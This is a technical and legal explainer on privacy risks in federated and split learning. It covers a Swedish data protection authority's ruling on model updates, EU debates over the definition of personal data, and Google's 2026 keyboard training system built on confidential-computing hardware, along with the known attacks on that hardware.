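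DataSHIELD's developers agreed to block the commands involved, and the default mode now does so. Avraam and colleagues accept that an authorised analyst may find other methods. An attack that needs hundreds of unusual requests should show up in the log, but automatic blocking was still under development in 2025. Svennblad and colleagues knew of no malicious attack of this kind on DataSHIELD by October 2026. They say its protection depends mainly on organisational safeguards and controlled outputs, and lacks the formal guarantee that differential privacy would give.

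### Counts, scores and participation records

Federated training systems often send similar numbers in every round without such checks. A developer can decide for each one whether a less exact version would do:

| Flow | Does the coordinator need it? | Round it? | Pool it? | Delay it? | Drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example counts | Only the total, to weight the average | Yes | Yes | No, if they set the weights | Yes, if all participants have equal weight |
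| Label counts | Not for averaging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Loss and accuracy | Usually only the overall score | Yes, if many records | Yes | Yes | In most rounds |
| Participation records | During the round | Yes, dates instead of exact times | Yes, as totals per round | Little benefit | After the round |
| Split-model activations and gradients | Yes, for each record | At some cost in accuracy | No | No benefit | Only by not splitting the model |

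To weight the average without seeing individual counts, each participant can multiply its update $g_k$ by its count $n_k$. Secure aggregation then reveals only the two sums in

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k\,g_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

If this is impractical, participants can round their record counts. A hospital that has 1,964 records and reports 2,000 gets about 2% too much weight, which is unlikely to matter.

Repeated label counts can reveal one patient's label by subtraction. If a hospital reports 40 scans with a tumour one week and 41 the next, and its total also rises by one, anyone who knows that Maria was the only new patient learns her diagnosis. Engineers who want to detect label imbalance could request one pooled count before training. However, withholding label counts achieves little if the coordinator can infer the labels from individual gradients.

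Accuracy scores can also reveal a diagnosis. Suppose a model classifies 36 of a hospital's 41 patients correctly, or 87.8%. If one patient leaves and the score rises to 90.0% (36 of 40), the model must have misclassified that patient. A coordinator that has the patient's other data can run the model to get the prediction. If there are only two possible diagnoses, the true one is the one the model did not predict. Rounding to whole percentages would not hide this, because each patient accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 in a hospital with 2,000 patients.

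A malicious coordinator could send two models that differ only in their prediction for one patient, and compare the scores. This resembles the covariance attack, with models in place of made-up columns. Participants can prevent it by pooling their counts of correct predictions. The coordinator can find faulty participants by publishing the overall score and asking each participant to compare its own score with it.

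Lam and colleagues showed that participation records can help a coordinator separate summed updates. A coordinator needs to know who is available during a round, but it can delete the names afterward and keep only the totals. If the application limits how often a phone contributes, the phone can keep count itself. Participation itself may also be sensitive if only one clinic's patients receive the task.

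### Activations and gradients in split models

In split learning, a participant runs only the first layers of a network and sends the activations to the coordinator, which runs the rest. During training, the coordinator returns a gradient, which the participant uses to adjust its layers. Split learning helps participants whose computers can't run a large model, as well as companies that hold different facts about the same customers.

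The coordinator receives separate activations for each record, as *LightSplit* (2026) emphasises. Secure aggregation can't hide them in a sum, because the coordinator has to process each one.

A coordinator with a copy of the participant's layers $f$ can search for the record whose activations best match the observed ones, $h$:

$$x^*=\arg\min_x |f(x)-h|^2$$

It can also train a second network to turn activations back into images. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes both methods for deployed models, so the risk continues after training.

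Keeping the participant's layers secret gives limited protection. *LightSplit* reviews an attack called UnSplit, which requires knowing only the layers' architecture and estimates their parameters and the record together. Another attack, FORA, trains a substitute for the missing layers on public data. According to *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a third attack, PCAT, works even without knowledge of the architecture.

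A malicious coordinator can manipulate the gradients it returns to make the participant's layers easier to invert. FSHA is the best-known attack of this type. But *LightSplit* reports that SDAR, in which the coordinator follows the protocol, reconstructs records just as well. A participant that checks only for manipulated gradients would therefore miss SDAR.

Language models are also vulnerable. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one attack that searches for tokens whose activations match, and another that combines this search with gradient matching. A coordinator with a copy of the whole model can also work out the labels. When a model learns to predict the next word, the labels are the participant's text shifted by one word, so recovering them exposes the text.

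The returned gradients can expose labels to the party that receives them. Suppose a bank knows which customers defaulted on a loan, and a retailer's part of the model feeds directly into the bank's risk score. For a customer with a predicted default risk of 10%, the gradient of the usual loss is $0.1-1=-0.9$ if the customer defaulted and $+0.1$ if not, so the retailer can tell from the sign whether the customer defaulted.

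Some systems combine split learning with federated averaging, so participants send model updates as well as activations. An attacker can combine the two to make reconstruction easier, according to *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025).

Researchers have proposed defences that compress, mask or scramble the activations, but the tests have limits. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), which covers medical images, trained attackers on first-round activations paired with the original images. This makes the test harder to pass, since a real coordinator would rarely have the originals. But the test did not include attackers that adapt to the defence over several rounds, so a defence that passes could still fail during longer training. If every participant holds complete records and can run the whole model, the developer can avoid the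 problem by not splitting the model.

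## Two Swedish health-care providers and the legal status of model updates

A hospital that joins a federation needs a legal basis for sending patient data to anyone else, so it needs to know whether the law treats its model updates as patient data. Two Swedish health-care providers raised this question with Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, in 2022. In *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), IMY concluded that they might disclose patient data to each other even though neither planned to share any records.

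### The planned model

Region Halland, which runs public health care in a county on Sweden's west coast, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in neighbouring Gothenburg wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. IMY made the project its first "regulatory sandbox", a series of workshops in which the authority advises on a planned system but grants no exemption from the law.

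The providers planned an ordinary federated system. Each would train the model on its own patients' data for an agreed number of passes and send the weights to a central server, which would return the combined weights for the next round. The training data consisted of variables such as sex, age and length of stay, and whether each patient was readmitted. The model outputs the probability that a patient will be readmitted.

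The providers built this system as a pilot and used no real personal data in it. IMY therefore had no test results from real patients' records and based its assessment on the providers' own description of possible attacks.

### How IMY reasoned

IMY first considered the local training, which involves processing personal data even if nothing leaves the hospital. It found that the providers appeared to have a legal basis for it. Swedish law lets health-care providers use patient data to improve the quality of their work, and IMY thought this could include developing an AI tool, although legislators in the 1990s did not have AI in mind.

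The harder question was whether the providers would disclose patient data to each other. They had told IMY that a local model might "remember" the records it was trained on, and that its weights could carry this information to the server. They described two ways one provider could extract the other's patient information using only the finished shared model and its own patients' data.

One attack was membership inference. The attacking provider enters records of its own patients and of invented ones into the shared model, then trains a second model to tell the two groups apart by the predictions they receive. It uses the second model to test other plausible patient records and excludes its own patients from the matches. Any remaining match probably came from the other provider, which means that patient has heart failure. The attack requires the two providers' patients to be fairly similar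 in age and length of stay.

The other attack was model inversion, in which the attacker starts with a random patient and changes the values until the predicted risk of readmission approaches 1. According to IMY's report, the resulting patient was probably in the training data. That inference is weak, because a high score shows only that the model predicts readmission for such a patient. An invented 95-year-old with a very long stay might score just as highly.

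The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail. IMY nevertheless concluded that it "cannot be ruled out" that the providers would gain access to each other's personal data. IMY's *English Summary* states more firmly that the providers "would be disclosing personal data". Both versions add that the conclusion does not apply to every form of federated learning.

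The assessment leaves out a more direct attack. In a federation of two, each provider can subtract its own weights from the average, so Halland could obtain Sahlgrenska's locally trained model in every round, not just the final shared model. Models trained on tabular patient data often have the kind of first layer from which later researchers recovered training records exactly, although several passes of local training would make that harder. IMY's conclusion was probably reasonable, but the attacks it described are not the best evidence for it.

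### Legal basis, responsibility and safeguards

If the providers were disclosing patient data, they needed a legal basis for that too, and IMY did not find a clear one. It read the rule on improving quality as covering a provider's own work, and was unsure whether the rule extended to disclosures. Swedish authorities must also give each other information on request unless it is secret, which patient data usually are. IMY did not examine whether any exception to secrecy applied. It didn't prohibit the project, but the providers still had no confirmed way to run it with real patients.

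IMY also left open much of the question of responsibility. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. IMY assumed that each provider was the controller for its own local training. It did not analyse who was the controller for the central server, whether the providers shared that role, or whether one provider could lawfully process data from the other.

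IMY did not require any particular safeguards. It listed several that developers could investigate:

- a simpler model and less training, so that the model remembers less about individual patients
- countermeasures against known attacks
- general security measures
- differential privacy

The pilot tested none of these. The list omits secure aggregation, which would not have stopped either provider from subtracting its own weights from the aggregate to recover the other's. Adding noise or more members would have helped more.

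### Did the ruling end the project?

Valadi and colleagues, who mention this case as a motivation for their study of image reconstruction, write that the project "was not extended" as a result of IMY's conclusion. They cite IMY's report, which cannot confirm this because it appeared before any such decision. According to the report, the providers were very positive about the pilot and expected to use what they had learned in their further work. AI Sweden's web page about the project, *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, does not mention what happened afterwards.

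The claim may still be true, since one of the study's co-authors works at AI Sweden and could know about the decision first-hand. Several other co-authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software and has an interest in how regulators treat it. Without a statement from the providers, it is unclear whether the project stopped and, if it did, whether the reason was IMY's conclusion, money or something else.

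Valadi and colleagues also say that IMY warned about gradient inversion, but the two attacks in IMY's report are different because both start from the finished model. Valadi and colleagues' findings about images therefore do little to address IMY's concern about a table of heart-failure patients.

They also claim that the Swedish stance has since softened. They cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), by Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, a government inquiry into privacy technology in public administration. The inquiry does want public bodies to use such technology more, and proposes no new legal requirements for doing so. It suggests that IMY might have reached a different conclusion if the providers had combined federated learning with other protections.

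But the inquiry does not speak for IMY, and it repeats IMY's central point that sharing a model can mean sharing personal data. It adds that using privacy technology does not give anyone the right to share data that the law otherwise protects. The political mood has become more favourable, but the legal problem the two providers faced remains. In the inquiry's autumn 2025 survey of public bodies, only two respondents used federated learning.

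Norway's data protection authority was less concerned about a similar plan. According to the inquiry, the authority ran a sandbox in 2022 for banks that wanted to train a shared model to detect money laundering. The banks would train it one after another, with a check for leaks after each turn. The authority thought the risk of someone recovering personal data was low, but hard to judge because the technology was new. IMY faced similar uncertainty but gave it more weight.

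### When information counts as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology and how it is developing.

Under this test, the recipient of a model update must be able to extract information about an individual from it and connect that information to a particular person. If Halland recovered the row "woman, 68, 3 days, readmitted", hundreds of women might fit that description. The row might identify one woman if it included ten more variables, or if she had also been a patient in Halland. IMY treated such rows as personal data but did not discuss how the other provider would connect one to a patient.

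IMY's "cannot be ruled out" is also a lower threshold than "reasonably likely". A couple of weeks of a specialist's time is not prohibitive, so the plan might have failed either test. The difference would matter more for a large federation, where an attack is conceivable but very unlikely to work.

The law can also affect which means are reasonably likely. In Breyer (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a website visitor's IP address was personal data for the website's operator. German law did not let the operator get the visitor's name directly from the internet provider. As the inquiry explains, the Court still found a lawful route, because the authorities could obtain the name, for example after a cyberattack, so the address was personal data. Without a lawful route, the answer could have been different.

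The Swedish providers could have used this argument. A public hospital would need a legal basis to attack its partner's model, and it is hard to see what that would be. IMY assumed an attacker with intent and did not discuss whether a hospital was reasonably likely to become one. However, a hospital could run the attack alone on its own computers, probably without anyone noticing, whereas the website operator in Breyer needed someone else to supply the name.

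### What European authorities expect

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024. According to the inquiry, the Board expects a controller that calls a model anonymous to be able to show that nobody can extract personal data from it, and to consider testing its resistance to attack. The Board says the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant, given the means reasonably likely to be used.

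The Opinion concerns AI models in general, not the updates exchanged during training. The 2025 *TechDispatch*, written by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) with the Spanish data protection authority, extends a similar approach to updates. It advises controllers to ask, when they first design the system, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange. The answer depends on the system, and if extraction is possible, the controller needs safeguards. The paper states that it does not represent an EDPS policy position, so it is useful only as guidance.

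Neither authority prescribes a test. The Swedish inquiry describes one common option, the "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people using public sources. This would be a poor test for model updates because attacks on them require specialist skills, and the most likely attackers are a coordinator or fellow participant that already has the model and employs people who understand it.

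The Court of Justice came closer to the question in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their identities with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had not told these people that it would share their comments, and some of them complained.

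The Court made two findings that matter here, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). First, coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding really prevents that recipient from identifying people. Second, the Court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's position at the time it collected the comments, when it knew who had written them. Whether Deloitte could identify the writers did not affect that duty.

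The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. If the same reasoning applies to federated learning, a hospital's update might not be personal data for a coordinator that can't extract anything from it. A successful technical defence could therefore free the coordinator from most data protection duties, but the hospital would still have to tell its patients who receives information derived from their records.

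### Two readings of the law

Lawyers can read these sources in two ways. On the cautious reading, an update is personal data unless the controller shows otherwise. The controller has the records and chose the model, so it is in the best position to test for leaks. Patients can't run such tests, and they would lose legal protection if the controller wrongly called an update anonymous. Attacks also improve, so an update that seems anonymous today may not stay that way.

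A controller can rarely prove that no attack will ever work. An authority that demands this proof will treat a noisy sum of updates from thousands of phones the same as one patient's unprotected gradient. Developers would then have less reason to protect updates, and hospitals might abandon useful projects over a remote risk.

On the other reading, the legal status of an update depends on what each recipient can realistically do with it. This reading fits the Court's 2025 ruling better and gives organisations more reason to adopt effective safeguards. The Swedish inquiry takes this view and adds that a recipient who keeps the data only briefly has less opportunity to identify anyone. A coordinator that deletes each update right after computing the average would therefore have a stronger case that the updates it receives are not personal data.

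This is difficult because the sender has to know what the recipient can do, including what other data it holds. The answer can also change if the recipient passes the update on, hires a specialist or suffers a break-in.

Applied to flows from this and earlier sections, the readings would probably lead to these results:

| What leaves, and who receives it | Personal data unless shown otherwise | Depends on the recipient |
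|---|---|---|
| One hospital's weights, to an outside coordinator | Yes, until good tests show that they reveal nothing about individuals | Yes, if the coordinator could extract a row and connect it to a patient |
| The average of two hospitals' weights, to each hospital | Yes, until similar tests are done | Probably yes, since each can isolate the other's weights and may know some of its patients |
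| A total from 6,500 phones with strong noise, to the coordinator | No, if the operator can document the protection | Probably no, if the coordinator never sees individual updates |

The readings differ most in the first row, and mainly when nobody has tested the system. Under the cautious reading, the lack of evidence then counts against the hospital, while the second leaves the outcome open. In practice, even a hospital that prefers the second reading needs evidence about the recipient, because it may have to defend its decision to an authority such as IMY.

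### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the second reading into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the new definition would have made identifiability depend on who holds the data. The proposal would also have let the Commission specify when coded data fall outside the GDPR.

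The member states removed the new definition. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported from a leaked copy that it was already missing from a draft dated 20 February 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The Council still has to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament.

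Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, had supported the change and objected to letting the body that enforces the law decide its scope. In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion. It wanted to keep the current definition and Recital 26, and worried that even the replacement wording could encourage too broad an interpretation.

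Deleting the proposal does not reverse the Court's ruling, which interprets the existing definition. A developer therefore can't assume that updates are always personal data, or that they fall outside the law because the recipient has no list of names. For now, the developer has to assess updates separately for each system and each recipient.

### "Your data never leaves your device"

A developer also has to describe the system to the people whose data it uses. The EDPS paper advises controllers to analyse the risk that someone could reconstruct personal data from updates or models, and to tell people about it. A notice that mentions only the benefits of local storage would leave out this risk.

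In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about privacy. It considers the overall impression a claim makes on a reasonable consumer, so a claim can be deceptive even if it is literally true. The video-meeting company Zoom encrypted its customers' meetings, but in 2020 the FTC accused it of promising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to them. Zoom settled the case.

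The promise "Your data never leaves your device" has a similar weakness. An engineer may take "data" to mean the original records, which do stay on the phone in classic federated learning. A user is more likely to think of anything that reveals what they typed. Suliman and Leith recovered most of the words from simulated phones' updates for Google's keyboard model, so the promise could be false as the user understands it even though the original records stay on the phone. If an update legally counts as personal data, the promise is also false in the legal sense, because the update leaves the device.

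A more accurate notice could read: "Your messages stay on your phone. Your phone uses them to calculate changes to our model and sends us those changes. We can see them only after adding them to the changes from at least 1,000 other phones." The last sentence would be justified only if secure aggregation or something equally strong enforced it. If the company's servers could read individual changes but the company barred its staff from looking, the notice should say that instead.

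## Google's 2026 keyboard system, which uploads encrypted raw data

*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) described federated learning as a way for Google to train models while the raw data stayed on each user's device. On 2 October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a Google system in which phones encrypt their raw training data and upload it to Google's servers. Google trains the model there, inside hardware whose contents it should be unable to see. Google already uses the system for its keyboard, Gboard, whose older model updates could reveal most of the words a person had typed.

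In the old design, phones had to compute gradients themselves, which limited the size of the model, and each round had to wait for thousands of phones to be free. Local storage also left a privacy problem, because users could, with a lot of effort, inspect the app on their phones but could not check what Google's servers did with the updates. According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, the same was true of Google's older systems for collecting statistics.

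### How outsiders can check a program on Google's servers

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. The operator's control software, called a hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. Google's system uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX to prevent this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory and block the hypervisor's access to it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it.

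Users also need to know which program the protected machine is running. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. Engineers call this remote attestation. Google publishes the source code, so anyone can compile it and check that it produces the same hash.

### One message, from phone to model

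Suppose Maria's phone holds the message "running late, the biopsy took longer", and Google wants to train a new keyboard model. The message then goes through seven steps:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from Google's key service, which itself runs in protected hardware. It checks that a public log lists the service's software and that the key comes from that software.
2. The phone checks that the log also lists the access policy, which names the only programs that may process the upload. It encrypts the message, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
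3. Google stores the encrypted upload until enough phones have contributed.
4. A protected server starts the training program and asks for the decryption key. The key service hands it over only if the server's attestation report matches the policy.
5. The program decrypts the uploads, computes model updates from them and adds noise.
6. The program releases the noisy model to Google's engineers, and the key service records the release.
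7. The key expires, and the key service erases it. Nobody can decrypt the upload after that.

The phone checks only the key service, because the training program may not start until days later. The key service then checks the training servers on the phone's behalf. The policy contains the full text of the training program and the hashes of the software that runs it, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. The log also prevents Google from quietly giving one phone a different policy from everyone else's.

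The record in step 6 stops Google from repeating the same training to reduce the noise. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that runs for 1,000 rounds and releases a model every ten. If its server fails during round 206, a replacement may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. If it resumed from round 195, it would release the round-200 model again with fresh noise, and Google could average the two copies to remove some of the noise. The key service keeps the record in the same memory as the keys, so wiping that memory to erase the record would destroy the keys too.

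Expiry also limits how long training can take. If keys last 30 days and Google spends six days collecting uploads, the program has 24 days to finish.

### Limiting what the model reveals about one phone

Encryption protects Maria's message on the way to the program, but the finished model could still reveal it. Like the old system, the program therefore caps each update at a maximum length and adds noise to the sum. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a cap, no finite amount of noise could hide every possible contribution. In Google's tests, each round used 6,500 uploads.

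One phone's data may contribute to several rounds, and its effects add up. Google keeps count with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a version of differential privacy that is convenient for long training runs. As before, $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ by one phone, and $A$ is the whole training procedure. The procedure satisfies zCDP with budget $\rho$ if, for every such pair and every $\alpha>1$,

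$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_x \Pr[A(D)=x]^{\alpha}\,\Pr[A(D')=x]^{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\rho\,\alpha$$

The left-hand side measures how different the possible results are with and without the phone. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to results that are much likelier with it. A smaller $\rho$ is more private, and it converts to the more familiar $\varepsilon$ by

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

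For normally distributed noise, the budget has a simple form. Let $S$ be the most that one phone can affect the whole training run, and $\sigma$ the noise multiplier, which is the noise's standard deviation. Both are measured in units of the maximum length. Then

$$\rho=\frac{S^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

$S$ depends on how often a phone takes part and how far apart its rounds are. The spacing matters because Google's method makes the noise in successive rounds partly cancel, so less of it builds up in the model. In a simplified version, each round adds fresh noise and subtracts half of the previous round's noise. Someone who sees every result can undo this by adding half of each round's result to the next. A phone then leaves a trace of 1 in its own round and 0.5 in the following one.

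If the phone takes part in two rounds far apart, then $S^2=1+0.25+1+0.25=2.5$. If the two rounds are adjacent, the traces overlap and add up to 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so $S^2=1+2.25+0.25=3.5$, and the same two contributions use 40% more of the privacy budget.

In the old system, Google could control the spacing between a phone's contributions only roughly, by making each phone wait, for example, six days. In one English-language run, a phone could take part up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The new system has all the uploads before training starts, so the program can go through all 11.8 million before reusing any. This reduced the maximum to three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart.

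For a privacy budget of $\rho=0.232$, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16. By the formula above, the maximum effect one phone could have on training fell from about 6.5 to 3.5.

This gain depends on uploading the raw data. A gradient is useful only for the current version of the model, so a server that stored gradients couldn't schedule them this way.

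### What Google measured

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on Japanese and English models:

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions | 8.5 million phones over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads in about six days |
| English model: noise multiplier for $\rho=0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English live test: budget $\rho$ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| The same budget as $\varepsilon$, at $\delta=10^{-10}$ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
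| English live test: training time | Two months | Three weeks |

The old system reached fewer phones partly because it required more work from each one. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point during its Japanese run, but 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones in the new system rarely failed because uploading is quicker than training. Each system's Japanese run was set up for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 19.5 million in total. Because the new system reached more phones, it could use most uploads just once, while the old system used each contributing phone more than twice on average.

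In the live test, 3.5 million devices received each version of the English model. The best model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. The old model's budget of 0.641 was recalculated assuming the newer noise method, which makes the comparison fairer.

Privacy improved, but by less than "a three times smaller budget" may suggest, since $\varepsilon$ fell by 44%. At an $\varepsilon$ of 4.7, one phone's participation can still make an outcome roughly 100 times as likely, compared with 4,000 times at 8.3. A sample policy in the same paper permits $\rho$ up to 0.58, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.9, so running on the new system doesn't guarantee a small budget.

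The models were also small, with at most 10 million parameters, and the researchers tried only one configuration for each. Larger models would probably need graphics processors, which the training system does not yet use.

### The argument for dropping the rule

Daly and colleagues had prepared for this change in 2024 with a definition of federated learning that requires participants to control their data but not to store it locally. Under this definition, participants should also be able to see what happens to their data.

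Under this definition, the new system addresses several of the reasons for keeping raw data local. Google can't reuse Maria's message to target advertisements, because the key service would not release the key to an advertising program. A thief who copied the stored uploads, or a court that ordered Google to hand them over, would get only encrypted data. Once the key is gone, Google no longer has a readable copy, even in its backups.

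In systems that summed phones' updates, a coordinator could weaken the phones' shared noise by adding fake phones, or alter the model so that one record stood out. Neither attack would remove the protection in the new system, because the program adds all the noise itself and releases nothing to Google before doing so.

The old system protected many users less than the rule implied, because most of Gboard's next-word models still relied on Google's own access rules in early 2024. Requiring Google to defeat a chip's security features is a clear improvement over those access rules.

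But calling this "control" overstates what users get. Google writes the phone software that checks that a policy is in the log. Maria can opt out of training, but she can't approve one program and refuse another. Google also has to change what it tells her, since "your data never leaves your device" would now be false even in the engineer's sense.

### Attacks on the hardware

One argument against the new system is that a coordinator that got past its protections would see complete text from millions of phones, rather than only model updates as in the old system.

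Protected hardware can leak information even when the hypervisor can't read a virtual machine's memory, because the hypervisor can often see which parts of the memory a program uses, and when. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) measured this leakage on AMD processors. One program it tested, an application Google had deployed, finds common entries, such as frequently visited web addresses, across many phones. The open-source version leaked information about individual inputs because its behaviour depended on the data. Adding noise to the final result doesn't prevent this, because the attacker watches the computation itself.

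Several of the study's researchers work at Google, and the software's maintainers acknowledged the problem. Chip makers consider such leaks the application developer's responsibility. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied similar leakage on Intel's TDX and found that most deployments leave it out of their threat models.

Other attacks break the protection more directly:

- **Reading the memory bus.** Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that watches data travel between the processor and memory. They extracted Intel attestation keys with it, which let them forge reports, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine.
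- **Dropping memory writes.** De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a small circuit board to make a server keep old data without noticing. On Intel's TDX, they could forge attestation reports.
- **Misdirecting the security processor.** *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. A malicious operator can read and change protected memory or forge valid reports.
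- **Stealing the root secret.** *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a way to extract the secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD processors, using only software.
- **Sampling leftover data.** *SKYFALL*, which The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported in November, recovers data that protected machines leave inside AMD processors.

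None of these studies attacked Google's keyboard system, but forged reports would be especially damaging to it because its key service relies on reports to decide who gets the keys. Google's sample policy requires a minimum security version of AMD's firmware, which should keep out machines that haven't been patched for known flaws. But someone who has a chip's root secret could presumably make an outdated machine look up to date.

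Physical attacks pose a more basic problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans to fix the first attack above, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues explain that chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use the hardware to avoid trusting the operator. If Google trains its models in its own data centres, it is responsible for the physical security of the machines in a design meant to restrain it.

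Users must also trust the chip makers. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that security ultimately depends on Intel's supply chain and firmware, or on AMD's security processor and its distribution of keys. Cheu and colleagues state that Google's design assumes the chip maker doesn't collude with Google.

Independent critics have focused on Meta's use of similar hardware for AI features in WhatsApp. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a blog post that accompanied an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says the promises of such systems are "built on shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find AI features less concerning when they run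 entirely on the phone. These objections probably apply to Google too, but a keyboard model needs data from many people, so phones must send something.

### Somebody has to read the log

Attestation shows which program ran but not whether it protects privacy. Daly and colleagues leave that judgment to the program's author and to outside readers of the log.

The researchers' sample program adds up a value from each selected phone and releases the total plus a random whole number between −10 and 10. It doesn't limit the phones' values, so if one phone contributed 1,000, the noise would hardly hide it. The researchers wrote the sample only to illustrate the programming interface, but a phone that checks only for a log entry would accept a policy containing such a program.

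Cheu and colleagues describe a flaw that is much harder to spot, in programs that choose the limit on contributions by looking at the data. Suppose a program sets the limit at the 83rd-smallest of 100 values, and Google wants to know whether Alice's value is 1 or 2. Google mixes her encrypted upload with 82 fake uploads of value 1 and 17 of value 2. Alice's value is then always the 83rd-smallest, so the limit reveals it. Google's statistics system avoids this by adding noise when it chooses the limit, but an outside reader would have to know to look for that step.

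The log also omits some code, because Google may load private code while the program runs, as long as that code processes each user's data separately. Readers can check that the public part of the program limits the private code's output and adds noise to it, so the private code shouldn't weaken the formal guarantee. However, it could pass data to the hypervisor through its pattern of memory use.

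Zhang and colleagues demonstrated such a channel, running at 497,000 bits per second, in a different system that accepts custom code. At that speed, code could leak a 20-character message from each of 17.8 million uploads in about 1.6 hours. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that side channels limit their guarantee for private code.

The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and found that attestation can succeed even when protection has failed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. For example, the system loaded some settings after the hardware had computed the hash, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code while the attestation report still looked correct.

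Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that such systems can protect privacy if developers get hundreds of details right. It also found that Meta had trouble making its software fully reproducible, and outsiders can't connect a hash to source code unless it is. Daly and colleagues say Google's software is reproducible, but they don't mention an independent audit.

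Verifying a program may not guarantee that a device connects to the machine running it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers could divert a connection to a compromised server even though the user's device had verified a genuine one. The flaw affected Meta's system. Google's phones encrypt data with a logged key instead of relying on a live connection to the training server, so the same attack may not work on them.

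### If a safeguard fails

The two systems fail in different ways:

| What fails | What the coordinator could learn in the old system | What it could learn in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of individual contributions | A phone's update, and from it most of the typed words | The full text of every upload whose key still exists |
| Noise | The exact sum of thousands of updates | The same |
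| Outside review of the program | Whatever the server's program revealed, since outsiders never saw it | Whatever a harmful program releases before someone reads the log |
| Deletion | Stored updates, which better attacks may expose later | Stored uploads, if someone also breaks the hardware |
| The phone's own software | Anything the keyboard can read | The same |

The first row matters most. The new system is much harder to break than the older models without secure aggregation, but a break would expose more. For the few older models that had secure aggregation, it is less clear whether the new system is better. A hardware flaw could not have exposed their individual updates, but fake phones or an altered model might have.

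Key expiry matters because the hardware may have flaws. As long as the hardware works, only approved programs can read old uploads, so deleting a key late does little harm. But the longer a key exists, the more likely it is that someone will discover an attack that works while the key can still be stolen. Google's key service has no trustworthy clock of its own, so it takes the time from Google's machines. A badly wrong clock would stop phones from uploading, which gives Google a reason to keep it accurate. Google could presumably still slow the clock after collecting the uploads it wanted, and Cheu and colleagues accept that outsiders can't verify key expiry.

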